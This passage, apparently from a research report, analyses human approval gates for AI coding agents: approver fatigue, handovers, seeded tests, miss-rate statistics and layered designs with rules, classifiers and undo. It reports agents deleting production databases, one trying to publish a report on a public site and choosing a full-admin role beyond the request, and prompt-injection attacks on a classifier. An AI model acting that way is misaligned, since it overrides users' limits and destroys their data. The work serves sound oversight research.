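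Experiments on the breaks themselves also found little effect on accuracy. Buser and colleagues had earlier given professional screeners an hour of simulated baggage to check, some with a 10-minute break after every 20 minutes and some with none. The breaks reduced distress but did not improve detection. They also describe an experiment in which novices did equally well with 10-minute breaks, 5-minute breaks or breaks whenever they liked. A longer laboratory study, however, found that professional screeners detected fewer threats after the first hour. They also raised fewer false alarms, so they had probably become more willing to call a bag safe rather than worse at telling safe bags from dangerous ones.

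This evidence supports limiting approvers' pace of work more than it supports a fixed 20-minute limit. A programmer who answers 200 prompts in an eight-hour day gets one every 2.4 minutes on average, and a compulsory break would probably do little for their accuracy. Someone who clears a queue of requests from dozens of agents is more like a screener at a busy checkpoint. But approvers will be busy at a slower pace than screeners, because reading a command and its context takes longer than looking at a bag.

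### Few tests with AI requests

Few studies have tested rotation among people who approve AI requests. Mitchell and colleagues propose breaks, rotations and shifts but do not test them. Yu and colleagues do not compare teams that rotate with teams that don't.

Simulations can't settle what rotating approvers changes, because their results depend on their assumptions about rest. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) models a system that decides which cases to pass to a person who tires. It leaves out short-term recovery by design, so it can't show what effect a break would have.

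The simulated reviewer in *Oversight Has a Capacity* doesn't recover either, but the model's formula can be applied to several reviewers. With a capacity of 50, one reviewer averages 44.4 mistakes in 125 reviews. Two reviewers who split the work would average 3.4 between them, and three would make none. Rotation looks so effective only because the model's fresh reviewer never makes a mistake. Turan calls for a study that measures how real reviewers tire, which could also include a group that rotates.

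### What a handover can lose

Shortly before Grigorev agreed to `terraform destroy`, he copied an archive of his old state file to the new computer. A colleague who took over at that moment would not have known about the archive. They might have asked an obvious question that Grigorev had not thought to ask, such as what the command would delete, or they might have assumed that he had already checked.

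New approvers need time to catch up after each handover, which limits how often rotation is worthwhile. The staff whose miss rate doubles halfway through a shift miss 1.5% of dangerous requests on average. Suppose fresh replacements miss 1% once they have caught up, but more before then. If one dangerous request in ten arrives while they are catching up, rotation lowers the average only if they miss fewer than 6% of those requests. If more frequent handovers raise that share to one in five, the limit falls to 3.5%.

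Rotation also makes it easy to lose track of refusals, and a successor who doesn't know about one has to judge the request afresh when it returns. Suppose fresh replacements have cut the company's yearly risk from 78.0% to 63.4%. If half of the 100 dangerous requests then come back once after a refusal, each time to someone who doesn't know about it, the staff must make 150 correct refusals to avoid a miss that year. At a miss rate of 1%, the yearly risk is 77.9%, almost as high as it was before rotation.

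A successor may also miss the warning that comes from seeing the agent fail. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, the agent sometimes produced code that visibly failed its checks. Participants fixed a hidden defect in 12 of 24 cases when it was in the next task, but in only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The samples are small, but the results suggest that seeing an agent fail makes people more careful for a short time. An approver who takes over just after a failure therefore needs to be told about it.

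The program that runs the gate should therefore keep this information with the agent's task instead of relying on the approver's memory. The record should include the user's instructions, what the agent has changed so far, its recent failures, any question the last approver left open, and every refusal with its reason. When a similar request returns, the approval prompt should show the earlier refusal. To recognise a reworded request, the program would have to compare what the commands do as well as their text.

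Standing permissions, such as those Claude Code saves for a project, belong in the record too. A colleague who takes over the same setup may never see the requests their predecessor approved in advance. The program could show the newcomer these permissions or cancel them at each handover.

The record should not include reassurance, however. A note that the agent has behaved well all day would prime the next approver, much as nurses prime each other. Passing on refusals may also bias the next approver, but towards caution, which is safer when a miss could be catastrophic.

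The company also needs to store who answered each request, when, how many requests they had already handled in that session and how recently they had taken over. Without those details, it can't tell whether its misses come from one weak approver, tired approvers or the handovers.

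## How can a gate be tested, and how much can a test prove?

A company can measure its approvers' miss rate with seeded tests, which are harmless imitations of dangerous requests placed among real ones. The approver answers a test like any other prompt, but the program behind the gate runs nothing. Anthropic's experiment with paid testers worked this way, with one planted prompt per session. In everyday use, the program must also discard any standing permission the approver grants in response to a test and keep any typed refusal from reaching the agent.

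Airports already test baggage screeners this way. They add fake threats to the screeners' X-ray images, a practice called threat image projection. The European Commission has rules for these systems that a company could copy. The screener must get no sign that a fake is coming. Airports must be able to set how often fakes appear, and the system must keep each screener's results for at least 12 months. Some systems show a complete recorded image of a bag with a threat inside, and their libraries must be large enough that a screener is unlikely to see the same image twice in 12 months.

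Some gates have an automated classifier that screens requests before a person sees them. Testing the person with an imitation dangerous request that the classifier would have blocked gives little evidence of how they handle the requests it lets through. Dangerous requests that the classifier has wrongly allowed make better test material.

The company should record the type of each request, because the average miss rate depends heavily on the mix. Players of the scalex.dev game missed 11.7% of obviously destructive commands and 35.0% of those that reached beyond the task. If a test had nine obviously destructive commands for every one that reached beyond the task, these players would miss 14% overall. With the opposite mix, they would miss 33%. Players also improved over the first few commands and got worse again towards the end of a run, so the company should plant its tests at random points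 in the session. It also needs to count refusals of safe requests, since otherwise someone who refuses everything would get a perfect score.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose approvers refuse all of n seeded tests. If their true miss rate is p and the tests are independent, the chance of such a record is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit is the miss rate at which a clean record would happen only 5% of the time:

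(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0, to one decimal place. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend this rule to surgeons who report no complications in a series of more than 30 patients. For approvers, 300 tests without a miss put the upper limit on the miss rate at 1%. It takes about 3,000 such tests to show a miss rate below 1 in 1,000, and about 30,000 to show the 1 in 10,000 that the company in the running example needs.

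Even good approvers may miss at least one of 3,000 tests. If their true miss rate were 1 in 10,000, ten times better than a standard of 1 in 1,000, this would still happen 26% of the time. A single miss raises the upper limit on the miss rate from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so the company would need about 4,700 tests in total to show that the approvers meet the standard.

High miss rates are much easier to measure than low ones. With 1,053 testers, Anthropic could measure a miss rate of 86.4% to within about two percentage points. A thousand tests without a miss would leave a narrower range, from 0% to 0.3%, but the company's risk depends on where in that range the true rate lies. With 100 dangerous requests a year, a miss rate of 0.3% means a 26% chance of at least one miss in a year, while 0.01% means a 1% chance.

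The tests also have to differ from one another. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to try 72 attacks on Claude Code's automatic mode, ten times each. The attacks hid malicious instructions in material the agent would read, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against the newest Claude models. If all the attempts were independent, the upper limit on the success rate of such attacks is 0.4%. If ten attempts at the same attack always end the same way, there were only 72 tests, and the limit is about 4%. The scalex.dev game has a similar weakness, because its players made about 139,000 judgments on only 37 different threats.

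### Two approvers need a joint test

Suppose the company tests two approvers separately and each refuses 300 out of 300. The upper limit on each approver's error rate is then 1%. Multiplying the two limits gives 1 in 10,000, apparently after 600 tests instead of 30,000.

If the two approvers' misses were independent, this result would be too cautious. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that combining such limits makes the result more pessimistic than the limits themselves. But separate tests can't establish independence. If both approvers missed the same 1 in 200 dangerous requests, their joint miss rate would be 1 in 200, fifty times the calculated figure, and they would still have a 22% chance of both getting through the same 300 tests without a miss.

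Testing two checks separately mainly gives an upper limit on how often both miss the same case. In Anthropic's experiment, the separate results were consistent with any joint miss rate from 0% to 11.0%, the classifier's own miss rate. Calculating the actual joint rate, 10.4%, required paired counts, which record how both checks did on each case.

The company therefore has to send the same seeded request through both approvers and count how often both allow it. The test should match normal conditions. The first approver should know that a second check follows, since knowing this may make people less careful, and the second should see as much of the first approver's answer as they usually do.

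Testing the second approver only on requests that the first has missed doesn't save much testing. Establishing a 1% limit on the second approver's miss rate for these requests takes 300 of them, and a first approver who misses 1% would need about 30,000 tests to produce that many.

### Tests that change the approver

The company could run 30,000 tests a year by adding 3% to its million requests. At the 33 seconds that people typically took with the best display in the study by Hossain and colleagues, the tests would take about 275 hours of staff time. But the staff would see 300 imitations for every real dangerous request, and the two together would make up about 3 in 100 requests, up from 1 in 10,000. People miss fewer targets when targets are common, so the staff would probably do better than they did before the tests began. In one experiment by Becker and colleagues, students found 68.0%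 of the rare targets in an ordinary session and 75.6% when the session also contained extra, planted ones.

This matters less if the tests never stop, because the extra alertness then helps with real requests too. A company that tests for a month and stops can't assume the result still holds. The alertness may also extend only to the kinds of danger the company plants, as it did for the students. The company could measure how much the tests affect its staff by planting ten times as many dangerous requests for some teams as for others and comparing their miss rates.

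Approvers who recognise a test may behave differently from usual. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs American airport screening, sends undercover testers through checkpoints with fake weapons and bombs. *Aviation Security*, a 2016 report by the US Congress's audit office, the GAO, found that screeners did worse when a contractor repeated these tests at 40 airports than when local staff had run them. Officials suspected that the local tests were not secret enough, partly because airports struggled to find testers the screeners wouldn't recognise.

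GAO's *Aviation Security* (2019) found that detection rates at passenger checkpoints were still higher when local staff ran the tests than when headquarters staff ran the same ones. One screener said that colleagues often knew a test was under way because officials kept using the same bag. Local teams also assembled their own fake bombs, so their tests may have differed in difficulty as well as secrecy. The detection rates are classified, so outsiders can't tell how large the difference was.

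Software can insert a fake prompt without the undercover tester that an airport checkpoint requires, but approvers still talk to each other. TSA's inspection office tests several checkpoints at once and leaves after the first round, because it can't reliably stop word from spreading. A company could likewise send a new fake prompt to many approvers on the same day and then retire it.

### Imitations that are too easy or too hard

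In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) had 51 professional screeners rate 600 projected images from their airport. The screeners judged 34% of the images unrealistic. Some threats seemed to pass through another object in the bag, and others lay where no attacker would put them, such as a gun on top of a small purse.

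Screeners at that airport caught 88% of projected threats. If they caught every unrealistic one, they caught only 82% of the realistic ones. Riz à Porta and colleagues conclude that the scores probably overstate how well screeners detect real threats. They still consider the scores suitable for comparing screeners, because those who do well on projected images also tend to do well in a certification test.

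A planted prompt can look just as artificial. If the program changes only the command, the new command may not match what the agent has just said it will do, and the approver may refuse it for that reason. A convincing prompt needs a matching history, which takes more work to write.

Simulated dangers can also be harder to catch than real ones. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked Claude Code's classifier with synthetic requests, and the classifier's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Anthropic warns against reading the 7% as the miss rate on real traffic, because Apollo built the attacks to find the classifier's weaknesses. The classifier also improved on a set of attacks that Apollo had kept from Anthropic, so it had not just learned the test. Companies that train their approvers also need to hold back some test requests, to check that the approvers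 have not just learned the ones used in training.

Someone writing imitations to test people can easily write one that nobody could recognise from the prompt. Experts with plenty of time and full information should judge each imitation first, and the company should separately score any that depend on facts missing from the prompt. TSA reviews images that screeners often miss in case they are unrealistically difficult, and may replace those that screeners nearly always catch with harder ones. Using harder images is good for training, but a falling score may then reflect only the change in difficulty. A company that wants to track its miss rate over time should keep the difficulty of its tests steady.

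### A year without an incident

A year of agent work without any known problems is weak evidence that a company's gate works if few dangerous requests arrived, or if nobody noticed the ones that were approved.

Suppose the company starts out thinking that its gate is equally likely to be good, with a miss rate of 0.1%, or bad, with a miss rate of 10%. Let G be the chance of a year without a known incident if the gate is good, and B the chance if it is bad. After such a year, Bayes' rule gives

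probability that the gate is bad = B / (B + G)

If the year includes 10 dangerous requests and every miss is noticed, B is 0.9^10, or 34.9%, and G is 0.999^10, or 99.0%. The probability that the gate is bad then falls from 50% to 26%. The table repeats the calculation for other cases.

| Dangerous requests in the year | Misses that someone notices | Chance of no known incident, good gate | Chance of no known incident, bad gate | Probability that the gate is bad |
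|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | All | 90.5% | 0.003% | 0.003% |
| 100 | One in five | 98.0% | 13.3% | 12% |
| 10 | All | 99.0% | 34.9% | 26% |
| 10 | One in five | 99.8% | 81.7% | 45% |
| 1 | All | 99.9% | 90.0% | 47% |

The company rarely knows which row it is in. A year without incidents may just mean that dangerous requests were rare, so it offers little reassurance if the agents are about to get riskier work. Fifty seeded tests without a miss would reduce the probability of a bad gate from 50% to 0.5%, because the company knows that all fifty requests should have been refused and that they were.

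How much a test proves also depends on what the company believed beforehand. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) discusses a new contrast agent for X-rays that caused no serious reactions in 167 patients. The 3/n rule gives an upper limit of 1.8% for the rate of such reactions. But the old agent caused them in only 0.15% of patients, and if doctors expected the new one to be similar before the test, the limit drops to 0.11%.

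Suppose two analysts are estimating approvers' miss rate. The first starts with a belief equivalent to 1 miss in 100 imaginary tests. The second has read the experiments of 2026 and starts with the equivalent of 5 misses in 10. Each adds the real results to the imaginary ones. After 3,000 real tests with no misses, their estimates are 1/3,100 (0.03%) and 5/3,010 (0.17%). The estimates still differ by a factor of five, and more tests with no misses would hardly change that. If the approvers had missed 30 of the 3,000, the estimates would be 1.0% and 1.2%.

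Winkler and colleagues also caution against treating the upper limit as the best estimate. If an old gate missed 5 of 1,000 tests and a new one missed none of 200, the old gate's measured rate is 0.5% and the new gate's upper limit is 1.5%. A company that compared those two figures might keep the worse gate just because it had run more tests on that gate.

### Bad gates fail quickly

A gate is worth testing even though proving it good enough takes 30,000 tests, and the tests may mislead anyway. The gates that researchers tested in 2026 had miss rates far above 1 in 10,000, and it takes far fewer tests to find that out. At a miss rate of p, about 3/p tests give a 95% chance of seeing at least one miss, which means 30 tests for a miss rate of 10% and 300 for 1%.

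Twenty test prompts at half a minute each take ten minutes. If approvers miss 17 of these first 20, the 95% interval for their miss rate runs from 62% to 97%. A single miss in the first 100 tests is strong evidence against a miss rate as low as 1 in 10,000, because approvers that reliable would have only a 1% chance of missing any of the 100.

Small tests can also show whether a fix has worked, if the miss rate was high to begin with. Players of the scalex.dev game missed 52.5% of the commands that hid an attack behind a familiar script name. If a new display showed what the script would do and halved that rate, 50 tests before the change and 50 after would have about an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a drop from 1% to 0.5% with the same probability would take about 4,700 tests before and 4,700 after.

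## Which gate designs can keep cumulative risk under a stated limit?

The company in the running example wants a yearly risk of no more than 1%, and its staff are unlikely to become a hundred times more careful. It can spread the improvement over three quantities instead:

expected irreversible misses = dangerous requests reaching the approvers × miss rate × share of misses the company cannot undo

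The chance of at least one irreversible miss never exceeds this expected number, so a design meets the limit if the product is 0.01 or less. (A company that also wants to avoid damage it could repair should leave the last factor at 100%.)

With 100 dangerous requests, a 1% miss rate and no way to undo anything, the product is 100 × 0.01 × 1, or 1. If fixed rules block 90 of those requests before anyone sees them, and the company can reverse 90% of the misses, the product falls to 10 × 0.01 × 0.1, or 0.01. This just meets the limit, even though the staff are no more careful than before.

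Multiplying the three averages assumes that they are independent, so that requests that get past the rules are no harder to recognise than the ones the rules block, and misses among them are no harder to undo. This is optimistic because people write rules for the dangers they can foresee, which are probably also the easiest for approvers to recognise. In the earlier example, approvers could not recognise 10 of the 100 dangerous requests from the prompt. If the rules blocked only the other 90, the approvers would miss all 10, and the yearly risk would be 65% even if the company could undo 90% of the misses.

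The 1% miss rate is also optimistic. Anthropic measured a miss rate of 86.4% among its paid testers. At that rate, the same design gives 0.864 expected irreversible misses and a yearly risk of 59.5%, compared with 65.1% with no human reviewer.

### Fixed prohibitions

A fixed prohibition blocks an action even if someone would have approved it. According to Anthropic, a "deny" rule in Claude Code applies in every mode, including the one that skips permission checks. Such a rule works as well on the thousandth request as on the first, so its value depends mainly on how many dangerous requests it covers.

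Rules that describe commands tend to leave gaps. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of coding agents misusing files. To prevent deletion by blocking commands, a company would have to list `rm`, `unlink`, `find -delete`, Python's `os.remove` and many others. In 77 of the reports, the restrictions on an agent's built-in file tools did not cover the shell commands it could use instead.

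Prohibiting the effect is safer. If the agent's cloud account isn't allowed to delete the production database, the wording of the command doesn't matter. This restriction would have protected Grigorev's course records. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) describes a similar loss in July 2025, when an agent made by Replit deleted a production database. The agent was doing development work, but its configuration let it write to production.

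Covering 90% of dangerous requests may still be difficult. Wang and colleagues cite a test in which a language model wrote only 71% of the necessary safety rules for agents. If the missing rules let through 29 of the company's 100 dangerous requests, its yearly risk would be 2.9% instead of 1%.

Strict rules also block useful work, which gives people a reason to switch them off. In one report that Zhong and colleagues collected, a programmer disabled delete protection so that an agent could clean up duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

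### Classifiers that leave less for people to review

An automated classifier can stop actions that no rule anticipated. Anthropic describes three that its classifier blocked inside the company. After failing to upload a report to an internal drive, Claude tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. In another case, it was about to delete computing jobs running on hundreds of processors. In the third, a user asked it to set up read-only access to billing, and it chose a role with full administrative control. That last action would have been hard to catch with a fixed rule without also blocking legitimate uses of the role, because the action was dangerous in that it didn't match the user's request.

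The classifier also receives facts that a permission prompt may leave out. For example, it checks for unsaved work before a command that could discard it, and checks whether the destination is public before the agent shares code.

In the experiment with paid testers, the classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. If it also blocked 89% of the 10 requests a year that get past the company's rules, about 1.1 would remain. This is another optimistic assumption, because those 10 may be unusually hard for the classifier too.

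The company also has to decide which requests the classifier sends to human approvers. If it sends too many, approvers may tire or overrule correct blocks. Human review helps most with requests where the approver is likely to have relevant information that the classifier lacks.

### Changes the company can undo

Reversing 90% of misses, as assumed here, is hard for the company without special preparation. Of the harms where Zhong and colleagues could tell whether the user recovered, 40% were unrecoverable, 29% took substantial effort to repair and 31% were easy to repair. People are more likely to report painful losses, so 40% is probably too high for misses in general. If 40% of misses were unrecoverable, the design with fixed rules and a 1% miss rate would have a yearly risk of 3.9%.

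Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a filesystem that makes more changes reversible. It keeps an agent's changes separate from the real files until the user commits them, a technique called staging. After each command, YoloFS shows the agent which files have changed and lets the agent return to an earlier state.

The test of YoloFS used 11 tasks in which a routine command did hidden damage, such as a code checker that deleted source files. Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in 10 of the 11. With it, the agent noticed and reversed the damage in 8. In the other 3, it mistook the damage for normal behaviour. In one of these, a script copied the source code to a new folder and deleted the original, and the agent accepted this as part of the job.

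The changes in those three tasks were still waiting for the user's decision, so the real files were safe. But committing staged changes is itself an approval, and the user could miss the deletion too. To reverse 90% of such damage overall, the company's staff would have to catch about 63% of the damage the agent accepted. No people took part in the tests, so the results can't be used to estimate how much staff would catch. The agent's own success rate is also uncertain. With only 11 tasks, it could be anywhere from 39% to 94%.

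Staging also reduced the number of prompts, because Claude Code could change project files without asking and the user would review the result later. On 112 routine file tasks, Claude Code needed 0.4 permissions per task with YoloFS and 0.9 without, and it completed about the same share of tasks.

Some harm, such as a leaked password, is impossible to undo, so YoloFS asks the user before an agent reads sensitive files. Leaked secrets made up 17% of the harms and demonstrated attacks in the reports. If they were also 17% of the company's misses, perfect recovery from everything else would still leave a yearly risk of 1.7%. YoloFS covers only files on the user's computer, so for a cloud database like Grigorev's, a company would need backups that the agent's account cannot delete.

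### Clearer prompts and whole plans

Approvers do better when a prompt shows what an action will do. Zhong and colleagues found 31 reports in which the prompt didn't show this, such as a prompt for `python3 setup.py`, which runs whatever code the file contains. A YoloFS prompt names the file and what the agent is asking to do with it, such as reading a private key.

For the company with fixed rules and 90% recovery, switching from the conventional prompt to the best display in the study by Hossain and colleagues would cut the yearly risk from 43.2% to 21.7%. That is still far above the company's limit.

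Another option is to approve whole plans instead of single commands. If each plan covers 20 commands, a million decisions become 50,000, and approvers can spend longer on each.

A plan is limited because it shows only what the agent intends to do. Grigorev's plan to delete duplicates was reasonable until the agent unpacked the old state file. An agent may also carry out a step wrongly. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2026) found in a preliminary study with eight people that the most common error was a mismatch between what the agent described and what it did. One agent listed "click July 4th" as a step in booking a trip but selected July 9th.

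Suppose half of the dangerous actions are visible in the plan, and approvers miss 10% of those. If nothing checks the other half, the overall miss rate is 55%. Plan approval therefore works best alongside rules or a classifier that can stop the agent when it departs from the plan.

### When to ask during a long task

An agent can also pause partway through a task so that the user can check its work. Zhou and colleagues developed a model, first released in October 2025, that calculates when these pauses save the most time. The model follows a pattern they saw in their preliminary study, in which users first check whether the work looks right. If it doesn't, they go back through the steps to find the first mistake and tell the agent how to fix it, and the agent redoes the work from there.

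For each possible next checkpoint, the model calculates

expected time = confirmation time + P(no error) × time to finish + Σ P(first error at step m) × (time to find, correct and redo + time to finish from there)

where Σ means "add up over every step m since the last checkpoint". Longer gaps save confirmations but make errors more likely and more expensive to trace. The model works backwards from the end of the task to find the fastest schedule.

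Zhou and colleagues tested the schedules with 48 people who supervised a simulated agent as it filled a shopping cart, edited images and played a cooking game. Tasks took an average of 229 seconds with the scheduled checks, 13.54% less than the 265 seconds with a single check at the end, and 39 participants preferred the scheduled checks. Nearly all the benefit came from tasks with early errors, which the checks shortened by about 29%, while tasks with late errors took 4.5% longer.

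The model minimises time, not risk. It assumes that a check always reveals whether the work is correct (a miss rate of zero), but participants in the preliminary study missed an error in 5 of 40 runs. It also assumes that the agent can redo any faulty step. As an agent becomes more reliable, the model schedules fewer checks, even before a step that could destroy a database. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that they account only for time, and suggest that future work explore mandatory checks before high-stakes actions.

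Whether an approval prompt is worth its cost depends heavily on the possible loss. As a rough calculation, suppose a careful decision takes 33 seconds of a programmer's time at $60 an hour, so each prompt costs $0.55. If 1 request in 10,000 is dangerous and the approver stops 13.6% of those, the prompt pays for itself only if a dangerous action would cost more than about $40,000. With an approver who stops 99%, the threshold falls to about $5,600. Most commands in a programmer's own workspace could not do that much damage, but a command that deletes a customer database easily could.

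### A cap on requests

All else equal, expected misses rise in proportion to the number of requests, so the company can always meet its limit by letting its agents do less. With fixed rules, 90% recovery and approvers like Anthropic's testers, it would have to cut its million requests a year to about 11,600. Adding the classifier would allow about 96,000.

Few companies would accept a cut of more than 90%, but a cap on only the riskiest actions, such as deletions in production, may be practical. The cap has to cover actions the agent takes without asking as well as those it asks a person to approve. Otherwise the company could meet it by switching off approval prompts.

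The table compares the designs, assuming 100 dangerous requests a year, of which fixed rules block 90% and the classifier stops 89% of the rest. For the design that combines testers with the classifier, the overlap between their misses comes from Anthropic's counts.

| Design | Yearly risk if approvers miss 1% | Yearly risk with approvers like Anthropic's testers | Yearly risk with no approvers |
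|---|---|---|---|
| Approval only | 63.4% | Over 99.9% | 100% |
| Fixed rules | 9.6% | Over 99.9% | 100% |
| 90% of misses undone | 9.5% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| Fixed rules, 90% undone | 1.0% | 59.5% | 65.1% |
| Fixed rules, classifier, 90% undone | 0.1% | 10.0% | 10.5% |
| Fixed rules, classifier, 99% undone | 0.01% | 1.0% | 1.1% |

At the testers' miss rate, only the last design comes close to the limit, and its exact figure is slightly over. Undoing 99% of misses would be very hard if leaks were anywhere near as common as in the public reports.

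### Should people stay at the gate?

If the company's approvers were like the testers, removing most prompts would reduce protection only slightly. In the design with fixed rules, a classifier and 90% recovery, such approvers lower the yearly risk only from 10.5% to 10.0%. A million prompts a year would take about 4,400 hours of staff time at 16 seconds each, the median for a conventional prompt in the study by Hossain and colleagues.

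Unnecessary prompts can also make the necessary ones less effective. In 80 of the reports that Zhong and colleagues analysed, a contributing cause was that users had set their agents to run without asking. The researchers link this habit to the hundreds of prompts a session can produce. Anthropic reports that among business customers who adopted its automatic mode, users of the mode complete about 25% more code changes, though they may have been more productive anyway.

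Wang and colleagues argue that people are indispensable for now, mainly because users know things they never told the agent. A classifier may rate a command to restart a server as harmless, while the user knows that a colleague is in the middle of a demonstration on it. A better model would still lack that information. This is a good reason to consult the user, but not necessarily with a yes-or-no prompt. Wang and colleagues cite a study in which letting agents ask clarifying questions improved task success by up to 74%.

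They also point out that a malicious document that misleads an agent may mislead the classifier supervising it. Their April 2026 survey of 21 commercial agent systems found that 15 asked for approval during a task and none relied on a model alone to judge what the user wanted. They read this as evidence that automated checks aren't reliable enough. That evidence weakened in August, when Anthropic made a classifier the default reviewer in Claude Code, one of the systems they discuss.

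A classifier's mistakes can also affect all its users at once. Suppose 1,000 companies each have a 1% risk of a failure each year. If the failures are independent, about 10 companies will have one each year. If the companies all depend on a classifier with the same blind spot, there could be no failures for 99 years and 1,000 in the hundredth. Each company's risk is the same in both cases, but 1,000 failures at once would be much harder for society to absorb. People share blind spots too, though probably fewer than identical copies of one model.

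Accountability is another reason to keep a person involved, since someone can explain the decision and answer for it. But holding that person responsible can be unfair when they had no real chance of preventing the harm. In *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, the lawyer Nanda Min Htin gives the example of a self-driving Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The system had failed to classify the pedestrian correctly. Uber settled with the family, while prosecutors charged the safety driver, who had been watching a television show, with negligent homicide. Htin calls a person in this position a "liability sponge" and would require companies to design the human role around what people can do and to train operators for the system's failures.

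These arguments support a gate that sends people only a few requests, those where a miss would be irreversible. About 1.1 dangerous requests a year remain after the fixed rules and the classifier, and if the company can undo 90% of them, about 0.11 a year are irreversible. If people reviewed only irreversible actions, they could miss up to 9% of the dangerous ones and still meet the 1% limit. That miss rate is far easier to achieve than 1 in 10,000, but it is still lower than 11.7%, the lowest average in the 2026 tests. The company would also have to know which actions are irreversible, and Grigorev's case shows that even a system's owner may not know this.

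### What the law requires

The AI Act's rule on human oversight is less specific. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the text in force since July 2026, providers must design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand a system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, override or reverse its output, and stop it safely. The oversight measures must be proportionate to the system's risk and autonomy. An ordinary coding agent probably doesn't count as high-risk, but an agent that helps decide who gets a job or a loan might.

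For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, the Act requires at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority to separately verify and confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The requirement does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where European or national law treats it as disproportionate.

None of these duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to those covered by product-safety law. Systems on the market by those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

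Article 14 sets no maximum miss rate and no limit on how many decisions a person may review. It comes closest to requiring independence when it says two people must check "separately", but one poor image could still mislead both. European aviation law is stricter about workload and sets a 20-minute limit for baggage screeners.

Htin argues that laws of this kind require a person to be present without ensuring that they can do the job, and makes the same criticism of a Californian proposal for human approval of AI actions in critical infrastructure. Singapore does ask organisations, in its guidance, to audit their human oversight, and an audit could include seeded tests. The European Commission must still write guidelines on applying Article 14, and could use them to recommend a way to measure miss rates.
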